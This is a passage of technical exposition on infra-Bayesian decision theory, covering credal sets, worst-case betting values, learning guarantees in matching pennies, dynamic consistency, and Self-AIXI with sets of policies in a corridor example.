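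*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) calls such a set a credal set and defines it as a closed, convex collection of distributions. Suppose a bet pays 100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, and the bettor knows only that the probability of red is between 0.3 and 0.7. The bettor can represent this as the interval [0.3, 0.7]. A Bayesian who considers the colours equally likely would pay up to 50 for the bet. Under the worst-case rule, the bet is worth 30, and so is the opposite bet. A single probability couldn't give both values, because they would have to add up to 100. Requiring the set to be convex doesn't change the worst case, because the expected value under an average of two distributions lies between their expected values.

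A set of environments can contain the true one even if no program can describe the true one. For example, "the light is on at every even step, and anything may happen at odd steps" is a simple hypothesis that many incomputable environments satisfy. This is the main reason to use such hypotheses when an agent faces others as complicated as itself. In matching pennies, if the matcher's hypothesis is that the opponent may do anything, its best strategy is to toss a fair coin, which wins half the rounds on average against any opponent that can't foresee the toss. A narrower hypothesis is that the opponent shows heads with probability at least 0.7 in every round. If that is true, showing heads wins at least 70 percent of rounds on average, however the opponent chooses its exact probabilities.

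The aim is to learn which of several such hypotheses holds. For suitable classes, an infra-Bayesian learner should do at least about as well in the long run as the worst case of any hypothesis in its class that contains the true environment. Classes that contain traps are a problem, as they are for Bayesian agents. The guarantee sets a minimum for the agent's reward but doesn't ensure that its forecasts become accurate. In the matching-pennies example, the agent can reach that minimum without ever learning how the opponent chooses. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) accordingly compares such agents with ordinary ones by their worst-case performance.

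The theory gives no direct guarantee about self-prediction. An infra-Bayesian agent chooses a whole policy at once, as AIXI does, and its sets of distributions describe the environment, so it has no counterpart to ζ. Its own policy comes in through the update. If, after each observation, an agent discarded the branches that did not occur and took the worst case again, it might abandon a plan that was best in advance. Kosoy and Appel prevent this by giving each element of the set a constant that records the value expected in those branches. That value depends on what the agent would have done there, so the agent has to know its off-path behaviour, which it does because it chose the whole policy.

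One could give Self-AIXI sets of policies as hypotheses instead of single policies. In the corridor problem, the hypothesis "the agent presses R with probability at least 0.99 at every step" contains the agent's true policy, which always presses R, so realizability holds. But the worst policy in the set presses R with probability exactly 0.99, so an agent with discount factor 0.99 still values the corridor at 0.50 and takes the 0.6 outside. Changing the decision would require a narrower set, which the agent could justify only if it already knew more about how it behaves.
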